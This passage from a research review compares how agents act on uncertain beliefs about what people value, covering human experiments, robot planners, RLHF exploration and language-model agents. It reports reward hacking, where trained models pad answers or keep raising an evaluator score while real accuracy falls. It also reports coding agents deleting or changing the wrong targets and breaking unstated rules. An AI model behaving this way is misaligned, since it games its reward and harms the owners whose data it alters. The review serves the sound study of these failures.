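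People will give up a chance of reward to gain information. In the "observe-or-bet" task, a person can either bet on an outcome or use the turn to watch. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* cites earlier studies in which people watched more often when they were less certain, and finds in its own task that information influences people's choices less as their uncertainty falls. A Thompson sampler would never watch, because betting looks better under whichever hypothesis it has drawn. The archive assistant never asks its owner a question for the same reason. So people's exploration has a random part that resembles Thompson sampling, but people also seek information deliberately, which the sampling rule does not do.

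### Practised observers

In some tasks, people are too consistent to be drawing one hypothesis per decision. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, had three practised observers pick out faint black and white spots in visual noise, and repeated some of the trials. Only one observer knew that trials would be repeated. If the evidence on a trial makes one answer 70% likely, a person who matches that probability gives the same answer both times only 58% of the time. A person who always picks the more likely answer is inconsistent only because of noise in the senses or brain. On difficult trials, all three observers repeated their answers more often than matching allows.

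Murray and colleagues also compared earlier measurements of human efficiency with the highest efficiency that matching could achieve. Efficiency compares how well a person separates signal from noise with how well a perfect observer would. At 69% correct, a person who matches can have an efficiency of at most 44%. In one published contrast-detection task, people reached an efficiency of 83%.

Practice may explain some of this. Murray and colleagues ran a shorter version of the task with 22 inexperienced observers and could rule out only pure matching, with no other source of noise. Other studies have found that people match less as they gain experience. The results also don't rule out that practised observers take the majority answer from many samples, which would look much like picking the more likely answer.

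In *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates*, Sanborn and Beierholm (2016) asked people for quick estimates of the number of dots on a screen or the area of a rectangle. The answers were more concentrated on the most likely number than a single draw would be, but more scattered than if people had always chosen that number. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) propose that people draw several hypotheses in a chain, each similar to the last, and that this process causes most of the variation in their answers. If so, counting independent samples is a simplification, because a chain of similar hypotheses covers fewer possibilities than the same number of independent draws.

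Murray and colleagues suggest that matching is more likely when people see the evidence clearly but its meaning is ambiguous. Inferring someone's values from their actions is such a problem. For example, the archive's owner clearly deleted a folder, but it is hard to know why.

### Inferring what other people value

Most of these experiments ask about facts or about the participant's own winnings, so they don't show how people act on uncertain beliefs about someone else's values. The experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) are more relevant. A chooser picks one of two ways to divide points with another player, and a predictor guesses the choice. Suppose the chooser picks 4 points each instead of 5 for themselves and 1 for the other player. The motive could be generosity or discomfort at being so far ahead. Over repeated rounds with varied payoffs, a predictor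 can learn which motives are stronger.

Stanley and colleagues modelled the predictor as holding a full probability distribution over how much the chooser cares about each player's points and about being ahead or behind. The model updates this distribution after every choice using Bayes' rule, as an AI agent would when learning from behaviour. It predicted people's guesses better than models that don't use Bayes' rule. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sort choosers into a few fixed types, so people seem to treat motives as matters of degree.

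This is evidence that people keep track of a range of possible values, but not that they average over the whole range when they guess. Stanley and colleagues say that the brain might approximate the calculation by sampling. Their model uses the same number for how erratic the predictor thinks the chooser is and how erratic the predictor's own guesses are. A predictor who drew one account of the chooser's motives for each guess might therefore look like one who averaged over all of them but expected the chooser to be unreliable. The predictors also only had to forecast choices, whereas an assistant must act on someone's behalf, and a wrong guess can do harm.

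Choosers minded being ahead more than being behind, but the predictors started out believing the opposite. An AI agent that learned its prior from people's opinions of one another could inherit such an error, and neither sampling nor averaging would remove it.

Even if people sample one account of another person's values, a machine may have no reason to copy them, because it thinks at a different speed. In Vul and colleagues' model with equal gains and losses, an agent that takes a thousand times as long to act as to draw a sample does best with 31 samples per decision. That is still too few for Russian roulette, because the model assumes a wrong choice never loses more than a right one gains. The archive assistant doesn't need samples, because it can easily calculate the exact expected value of every action.

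## Experiments with planners and robots uncertain of their reward

The archive assistant can average exactly because it has only three value hypotheses. A robot's reward function may combine dozens of weights, each of which could take any value. Researchers therefore often approximate the posterior by drawing many reward functions from it. The robot still has to combine these samples, which makes this different from acting on one draw. It can average them, plan for the worst of them, or do something in between.

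### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, started from the fact that designers choose a reward function with particular surroundings in mind. If a designer has tried out a robot only on grass and dirt, the stated reward is good evidence of what the designer wants on grass and dirt, but no evidence about lava. Suppose the designer's true reward weights are $w^*$. The model assumes that the designer is more likely to state weights $\tilde w$ if a robot that follows them does well, by the true weights, in the design environment:

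$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that the robot encounters when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior over $w^*$. The design environment has no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it.

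The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wrote the reward for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then acted on a test map that was 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had features that marked each terrain. In the harder ones, it saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers, and the designer rewarded targets and dirt, penalised grass, and forgot that lava might exist. The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when no feature marked lava. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

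A robot that acted on one draw would have been much less protected. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, a single sampled reward function has an even chance of making lava attractive. The worst of ten independent samples fails to penalise lava only if none of the ten penalises it, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An agent that maximised the mean reward would treat lava as neutral and take any shortcut through it.

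The literal robot had neither a posterior nor a cautious rule, so the main experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the better use of the posterior.

Planning for the worst sample also requires a common zero point, which averaging doesn't. In the archive example without hypothesis C, compressing has the best worst case, 7 against 6 for deleting. Subtracting 5 from every payoff under A doesn't change the ranking of actions under A, but it lowers the worst case to 5 for deleting and 3 for compressing, so the planner deletes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The one that worked best assigned zero reward to the average features from the design environment, although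 they suspect that the right choice depends on the task.

They also found it safer to pick the worst sample separately at each step than once for the whole route. When there are few samples, picking at each step requires only one that penalises lava for the planner to avoid it, whereas picking once requires a single sample that is right about every dangerous terrain.

### An unknown tile

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that separates the posterior from the decision rule. A robot knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, which lies on the short route to the goal. It has seen one demonstration, which does not settle whether someone starting in the bottom right corner should cross that tile or go round it.

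Using the average reward, the robot values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, with the same beliefs, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round. A full posterior therefore doesn't make a robot avoid uncertain outcomes unless the decision rule uses the spread as well as the mean.

Bajgar and colleagues didn't test a sampling agent here, but their figures allow a rough prediction. The drop from 8.0 to 2.7 implies that the value of crossing has a standard deviation of about 2.65. If the posterior is roughly normal, the sampling agent would cross with probability

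$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{8.0-5.2}{2.65}\right)\approx 0.85.$$

There is a 15% chance that crossing is the worse route. The mean-reward agent crosses when it should go round 15% of the time, the sampling agent about 12% of the time, and the cautious agent never. The sampling agent does slightly better than the mean-reward agent because it sometimes goes round at random, but it is just as likely to go round when crossing is better.

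If the numbers are right, crossing is still the best choice on average. The cautious robot gives up 2.8 in expected reward for protection, and the posterior doesn't determine whether that is worthwhile. The robot goes around if it subtracts more than about 1.06 standard deviations, so its decision depends on the multiplier the designer chooses. In the archive, by contrast, the mean was enough to prevent deletion, because averaging discards the spread but still accounts for the size of a rare loss.

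*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines them as evidence about one true reward. The robot then plans with the posterior mean, which the paper describes as a simple approach that does not account for uncertainty about the reward.

### Weighing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose a point between averaging and extreme caution. If $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, their robot maximises

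$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)].$$

The second term, conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to human reliability.) At $\lambda=1$ the robot maximizes mean reward, and at $\lambda=0$ it considers only those worst cases. The problem is a linear program, so an ordinary laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

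When C had a probability of 0.4%, the full-posterior agent narrowly preferred deleting to compressing. With $\alpha=0.95$, the worst 5% of cases average −10.5 for deleting and 7 for compressing, and giving these averages 1% of the weight is enough to make the assistant compress instead. But if the designer never thought of C, the worst cases for deleting average 6, and the same assistant deletes.

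Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that passes through four stages of wear. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a growing risk of very high costs. They drew 2,000 reward functions and planned with different values of $\lambda$. The mean-reward policy never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate policies greatly improved the worst 1% of cases while slightly lowering expected return.

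In a second test, two kinds of caution led to different behavior. Each robot saw one demonstration that went through white cells and avoided red ones, but had to start from a part of the grid that the demonstration never covered. The mean-reward agent took a shortcut through red cells. A robot that guarded against low total return also took a shortcut, through a single red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the detour crossed many of them. A robot that guarded against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red altogether. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up, adds that this last kind of robot can still outperform the demonstrator. It can do more than the demonstrator did to seek out states that are very likely good under the posterior and to avoid states that are very likely bad.

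In this grid the method beat two older ones on average and worst-case return, but Brown and colleagues calculated these figures from the robot's own posterior. Bajgar and colleagues also checked policies against the true reward, on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each. They derived the posterior in three ways, then planned either for the mean or for the worst tenth of cases. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible. The last column shows the average return over the worst tenth of a near-exact posterior.

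| Posterior | Planning rule | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact | Worst tenth | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| New approximation | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| New approximation | Worst tenth | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| Older approximation | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| Older approximation | Worst tenth | 36.7 | 14.0 |

With a good posterior, the choice of rule hardly mattered in these grids, and the differences in the worst tenth were smaller than the standard errors. The choice mattered a great deal with the older approximation, which was overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Planning for the mean of this posterior did worse than acting at random, while planning for its worst tenth did much better than random. This is one method on one kind of task, but it suggests that caution may be most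 useful when the posterior is poor.

Caution can also rule out good behaviour. The best policy under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth, because it didn't avoid states whose rewards were still uncertain after the demonstrations.

### Errors in the model of the person

A posterior also depends on what the robot assumes about the person it learns from. Bajgar and colleagues varied the assumed reliability of the demonstrator, called $\alpha$ in the archive. With few demonstrations, the robot learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. In general, underestimating reliability slightly did less harm than overestimating it. This fits the archive, where assuming a reliability of 5 instead of 1 almost eliminated the hypothesis that protected the drafts.

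People may also weigh risks in a way that the robot misreads. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and learning from simulated users, who compared actions whose results were uncertain. Some users followed cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give rare events too much weight and mind losses more than they value equal gains. In its stronger version here, a loss counts three times as much as an equal gain, and the user gives a 1% chance $p$ the weight

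$$\exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{0.5}\big)\approx 0.12.$$

A robot that assumes its user weighs probabilities correctly can match such caution only by distorting the user's values. Even without the extra weight on losses, the robot would have to treat a collision as about twelve times as bad as the user finds it.

Tung and colleagues found that a learner that modelled these distortions had much lower regret with such users, and kept improving as it received more comparisons. With users who weighed probabilities correctly, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate. The study had no human participants. They also assumed that users overweight rare losses, whereas the students in Mason and colleagues' experiment, who learned the odds from experience, mostly neglected such losses.

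Both learners fitted a single best estimate of the reward, so the study doesn't compare ways of acting on a posterior. A full posterior wouldn't remove the error, though, because the wrong model of risk would distort every hypothesis in it.

### Robots that act on sampled hypotheses

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that acts on individual draws from its posterior. In each round, the agent draws two hypotheses, each covering both how the world works and what the person values. It computes the best plan for each hypothesis and carries out both. The person then says which result was better, and the agent updates its posterior. Unlike the assistant with the silent owner, this agent gets regular feedback about values. With high probability, its regret eventually grows no faster than order $\sqrt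 T$.

The experiments covered three simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm, and varied the amount of noise in the simulated preferences. One task had six states in a row, with a small reward that was easy to find and a larger one at the far end. Another used random environments with ten states and five actions. In the third, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent clearly outperformed a method that explores by taking random actions. Although the agent learned only which of two attempts was better, it performed nearly as well as an ordinary Thompson sampling agent that saw the numerical reward at every step.

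In the six-state task, most versions of the agent did better with slightly noisy preferences than with almost perfect ones. Accurate answers kept favouring the small nearby reward, and an occasional wrong answer helped the agent leave it.

These results support sampling when someone compares the outcomes and the agent can start again after each attempt. In the archive, carrying out two plans before hearing from the owner would be as risky as tidying two batches with a fresh draw for each. Describing the two plans and asking the owner which one they prefer would be safer.

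Three of the same researchers also helped take preference learning from simulations to people wearing robotic exoskeletons. A wearer can usually say which of two gaits felt better but not give a numerical reward for either. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) describes a study with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that walks without crutches. Its algorithm, CoSpar, learned from wearers' comparisons and narrowed the options to small regions of gaits that each wearer preferred.

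CoSpar chose from a library of gaits computed in advance. If engineers check every gait before anyone tries it, such a library can prevent bad trials no matter how the algorithm chooses. The library can't guarantee comfort, which the algorithm has to learn.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to many gait settings at once by searching along one line at a time through the space of possible settings. In simulations and human trials, the method needed relatively few comparisons. Preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but wearers differed in what they valued. A posterior learned from one wearer may therefore predict another's preferences poorly.

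### An assistant that averages over possible houses

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than twenty goals in earlier work on assistance games. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a reward of 1, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

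A neural network uses the person's actions to estimate the probability of each type of block in every cell. The assistant then searches possible action sequences, scoring each by its reward averaged over these probabilities. During the search, it also predicts what the person will do next and how that would change its estimates. It is therefore an approximate full-posterior agent that partly accounts for future learning.

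Averaging is manageable here because each reward depends on one cell, so the assistant doesn't have to consider complete houses one by one. Suppose a cell could hold one of three blocks, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Placing the most likely block has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant would do better to wait. A sampling agent would place whatever block its sampled house contained and be right 34% of the time, for an expected reward of −0.32. Sampling each cell separately would also produce a jumble, so a sampling agent would need a model of how the parts of a house fit together.

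When the assistant helped a simulated person build a house it had not seen in training, it built about 27% of the house. The person's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a separate model of the goal built at most 7%. Early in training, placing and breaking blocks mostly lost it reward, so it learned to do very little.

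Sixteen people then built a house alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how it handled corrections, since it often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

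This is good evidence that an agent can act on a distribution over a huge number of goals and be useful to real people. We can learn little from it about catastrophic risk, because anyone can undo a misplaced block with one action.

### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of the experiments by Hadfield-Menell, Brown, Bajgar, Novoseller and their colleagues, nor those in *AssistanceZero*, compares a single-draw agent with a full-posterior agent on the same task. The first three concern different ways of combining many samples or using a whole posterior. Novoseller and colleagues compare dueling posterior sampling with random exploration and with another sampling agent. *AssistanceZero* compares its Minecraft assistant with agents that don't act on an explicit posterior. The Minecraft assistant's success is therefore not evidence against sampling, nor is the success of dueling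 posterior sampling evidence against averaging. Without a direct comparison, estimates of how much the two rules differ in realistic tasks rest on theory and worked examples.

Adding a sampling agent to the random grids would be easy, since Bajgar and colleagues already have 5,000 posterior samples for each grid. The agent would draw one and plan for it. The average result is partly predictable, because the theorem of Ramachandran and Amir implies that no sampled policy can have a higher expected return than the mean-reward policy when the agent learns nothing further and its posterior is correct. The test would show how large the gap is, and whether it remains when the posterior is as inaccurate as the older approximation.

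A more useful experiment would give both agents the same posterior and a series of tasks in which some mistakes are permanent. Researchers could vary how often the person reacts, how long the sampling agent keeps a draw, and whether the true hypothesis is among those the agents consider. The full-posterior agent would need to plan for its own learning, because a mean-reward agent gives up exploration, which is the main argument for sampling.

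## Experiments with language models

Developers of language models face the same uncertainty as the archive assistant, because any set of human judgements fits many reward functions. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward function, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

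In this process, random sampling can decide which answers the raters see, which reward model the language model trains against, or how a finished agent interprets an instruction such as "tidy the archive". Most of the evidence for sampling comes from choosing answers for raters, where a bad draw does little harm, so we can infer little from it about an agent that deletes files.

### Choosing answers to show to raters

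Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested a method called double Thompson sampling. They represented uncertainty about the raters' preferences with ten reward models, each a small neural network with different starting weights. For each prompt, the agent works as follows:

1. The language model writes 100 candidate answers.
2. The agent draws one of the ten reward models at random and picks the answer that scores highest under it.
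3. The agent draws again and picks the top answer under the new draw. If it gets the same answer, it keeps redrawing, and after 30 failed tries it picks an answer at random.
4. A rater chooses between the two answers. After every 32 comparisons, the agent retrains its reward models.

If the archive assistant did this with written plans, deletion would appear in 92% of the pairs it showed the owner. No drafts would be at risk, because the owner would only read about deletion.

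The experiment simulated human raters with a larger reward model fitted to real human choices. Standard practice is to show raters two ordinary answers from the language model. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match what that practice achieved with 30,000. It also beat the best method that used a single reward model. A rule called infomax, which shows the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor.

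Their language model stayed fixed, and the agent only chose among the model's answers. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also trained the language model as feedback arrived, at three sizes from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Their Thompson sampling agent, SEA, needed fewer comparisons to learn than two other exploration methods.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish two situations that call for different behaviour. When a company pays raters to compare answers, the quality of the answers doesn't matter as long as the comparisons are informative. A bad draw is nearly harmless here because the rater rejects the answer and moves on. When the system serves real users, every answer matters, because a user might follow a bad one before the system has learned anything.

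In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove that when an agent learns from comparisons of this kind, its regret grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. The regret counts the losses from both attempts that the person compares, one of which can come from the newest policy and the other from an older one. The proof assumes that the agent's set of candidate functions contains the true one, so the guarantee does not cover misspecification.

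In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the newest large result, which uses disagreement among reward models instead of Thompson sampling. A 9-billion-parameter model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and simulated raters compared the pair on which 100 reward models disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained the conventional way on 200,000. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. Exploration accounts for only part of the improvement, because the method also trains the model continuously and includes a fix that stops performance from collapsing.

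Their selection rule is close to infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. One possible reason for the change is that the language model now improves during the experiment, so fewer of its candidate answers are too poor to be worth comparing. In any case, the advantage of random draws over deliberate information-gathering looks less certain than it did then.

These results concern values only in the sense of which answers a crowd prefers. In the simulation by Dwaracherla and colleagues, two verdicts on the same pair of answers matched only about 62% of the time, which they interpret as disagreement between raters. A reward model fitted to such data describes the preferences of a group and may describe those of any one owner badly.

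### Training against several reward models

Training searches for answers with high scores, so it also finds answers that score highly by mistake. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the language model learns to pad. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common defence is to fit several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ into one. The usual choices are

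$$\bar r,\qquad \min_k r_k,\qquad \bar r-\lambda s,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean, $s$ measures how much the scores differ, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Training on the mean corresponds to a mean-reward agent. The other two resemble the risk-averse robot planners of the previous section.

In this invented example, five reward models score a plain answer and a padded one. The penalty is one standard deviation.

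| Answer and its five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Padded, one reward model marks it down: 9, 9, 8, 9, 1 | 7.2 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Padded, none marks it down: 9, 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8.6 | 8 | 8.1 |

If only one of the five reward models penalises padding, the padded answer still has the higher mean score, but the two cautious rules select the plain answer. A developer who picked one reward model at random and trained against it would have an 80% chance of teaching the language model to pad. If all five reward models overrate padding, every rule selects the padded answer.

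Drawing a new reward model for each training batch wouldn't produce a sampling agent. In the standard methods, each training step is roughly proportional to the reward, so over many small steps the draws average out and the language model learns from their mean. A draw has a lasting effect only if the developer keeps it throughout training, and then every copy of the released model shares it.

Experiments support the pattern in the table. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced the harm from over-training on a reward model, particularly when the raters' labels were noisy. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were more robust than those built from one pretrained model. Even so, some failures appeared in every member.

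*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a matching theorem. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the trained model's true reward and the best attainable shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of reward models, so quadrupling $n$ roughly halves the gap. If the reward models share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best under the biased average.

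An ensemble can fail even when its members come from different companies. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small language model to solve school mathematics problems. Four evaluators judged its solutions: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward was their average confidence that a solution was right. It rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment did not test whether using the lowest of the four confidence scores as the reward would have delayed the drop in accuracy.

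That experiment concerns facts, and the researchers could see the failure because mathematics problems have answer keys. If the reward had represented what people value, they might have mistaken a rising score for success.

Separate reward models also take more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a design that takes less, in which one large network feeds several small ones. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both used a version of it. Sharing the large network probably makes shared errors more likely, and these can also interfere with exploration. If all the reward models make the same mistake about a pair of answers, they don't disagree about it, so a rule that selects pairs by disagreement never shows that pair to a rater.

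### Why random text is not a posterior draw

A trained language model may give different answers to the same question because, at each step, it assigns probabilities to possible next words and software picks one at random. This randomness alone doesn't make the model a sampling agent, because the probabilities apply to words rather than to hypotheses about what people want. To be a sampling agent, the archive assistant would have to act on "the owner wants space" in 60% of runs because the evidence makes that hypothesis 60% likely.

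Language models are bad at sampling options with the right probabilities, even when the prompt states them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a patrol that did this. Over 1,024 separate calls, the models inspected some servers so rarely that an attacker who had studied their choices would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. The models could still explain that a uniform choice was best. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar failure with a biased coin. A model told that heads has a probability of 0.7 can repeat the figure but doesn't produce heads at that rate. People who match probabilities, as in the experiments described earlier,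 are better at this than the models.

Raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random, didn't solve the problem. Training after the initial pretraining stage may be part of the cause. When Gu and colleagues asked one reasoning model for a random digit, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The pretrained version of the same model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

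However, when given a random number between 0 and 1, the larger models reliably converted it into a choice with the requested probabilities. A designer who wants the archive assistant to sample should therefore draw the number outside the model and have the assistant delete if the number is below 0.6, sort if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and compress if it is above 0.9.

Letting the model write its own random-number code is riskier. In some tests by Gu and colleagues, the software that ran the code seemed to start from the same seed each time, so separate runs gave the same result. Copies of the archive assistant could then share one draw without anyone intending it, which would create a risk of simultaneous losses.

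### Language-model agents that do sample

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested agents that decided whether to publish users' comments. Publishing a toxic comment brought a large penalty, while withholding a comment earned a neutral reward whether or not it was toxic. One agent made a single fitted estimate of each action's reward and chose the action with the higher estimate. The others used versions of Thompson sampling, which supplied randomness outside the text by drawing a set of model parameters from an approximate posterior. They then chose the action with the higher estimated reward under those parameters. All of them ended with lower regret than the first agent.

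As with the imaginary wolves, an agent that withholds a harmless comment never discovers its mistake. The experiment is good evidence for sampling when feedback is frequent and mistakes are tolerable. But the penalty was fixed, so the agents were uncertain only about which comments were toxic, and none of them planned for its own learning as a full-posterior agent would.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, implemented posterior sampling with three language models. The first writes a plausible description of the environment from a summary of what the agent knows and what it is unsure about. The second acts for a whole episode as if that description were true. The third updates the summary based on what happened. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) calls the verbal summary a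 compromise that gives up statistical rigour to make the method practical.

The results of Gu and colleagues suggest that this compromise could fail if a model asked for a plausible hypothesis keeps writing the most familiar one. An improbable hypothesis such as "some drafts are irreplaceable" might then come up far less often than its probability warrants, and the agent would lose the exploration that justifies sampling.

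*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats an ordinary coding model as an approximate Thompson sampler. Over ten rounds of feedback from tests, the model's programs became more alike but never identical, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence of Thompson sampling, because a model that produced the most likely program every time, apart from occasional random errors, would show the same pattern.

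### What agents do with unclear instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on software operations such as deleting old branches and rolling back releases. For each of 69 tasks, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target and in how much damage a mistake could do, but the correct action stayed the same. The researchers then checked what each agent had changed.

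Across five combinations of model and surrounding software, agents acted in roughly half to four fifths of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far 56% to 68% of the time, which is 27% to 46% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when several objects fitted a vague description.

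The agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared system and might be permanent (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A full-posterior agent should be much more careful when the possible damage is greater. The behaviour looks more like sampling or the plurality rule, which respond less to the size of a loss, although the agents may have missed the warning. To tell sampling from the plurality rule, a researcher would have to repeat one instruction many times and check whether the agent kept picking the same target.

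The agents asked questions in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, so those that asked more often weren't following the pure sampling rule, which never gives anything up to find out which hypothesis is true. The rate also depended on the surrounding software. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under its own developer's software but 10.5% under another program. The agents asked more when the target was vague, but not much more when the stakes were high.

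*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four sets of surrounding software on 48 computer tasks with different kinds of information missing or ambiguous, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and followed every rule, including rules that the instruction had left out. The agents' questions received no reply, so Huang and colleagues used runs with complete instructions to estimate how answers would have changed the results.

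| Missing from the instruction | Success | Estimated success if someone answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs or other context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules to respect | 0% | 3.2% |

The result in the last row is partly due to a harsh standard, since an agent can't be sure of obeying a rule nobody has told it. But this row is also the most like the archive. Agents without the rules finished the task as often as agents with full instructions, but usually broke a rule in doing so. They had little reason to ask because nothing seemed to be missing, and for the same reason, offering a way to ask doesn't help an agent that has never considered hypothesis C.

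In three identical runs, an agent using one of the models completed 40% of the unclear tasks at least once, but only 11% all three times. The agent might have read the instruction differently each time, or it might have read it the same way and made mistakes.

Neither benchmark measures how often agents choose an action that suits several readings, as compression does in the archive. The scoring by Ji and colleagues could even penalise such an action, because an agent that moved every candidate branch into storage that anyone could restore it from would have acted on the wrong targets. Both studies are about tasks and fix one correct reading in advance. Most of the models Ji and colleagues tested were small, so their results may understate how carefully the best agents now behave.

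### Choosing what to find out

An agent that asks also has to choose a useful question. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated that skill from drawing conclusions. People and language models had to find the one button out of four that lit up red 90% of the time, while the others did so half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, they named a button. Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the right one. A single red light raises the pressed button's probability to 37.5%, and a single green light lowers it to about 6%.

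The best possible strategy finds the right button 67.8% of the time. People found it about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Extended reasoning reduced losses from faulty conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0.

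The task involves facts and has no stakes beyond the final guess. If the same weakness applies to values, a language model might interpret an owner's answers well but ask the wrong questions. Training can help somewhat. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. This raised task success by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task on average. The reward measures how much the agent learns about the goal, not how much harm it avoids, so a question about a rare disaster would earn little reward.

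### Asking the same moral question again

A few experiments concern values directly. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations each judged the same healthcare cases ten times. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of repetitions, depending on the question. A sampling agent whose leading hypothesis had a probability of 0.7 would produce similar figures, but so would an agent with one settled view and some random variation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change the evidence about someone's values and check whether the answer frequencies changed to match.

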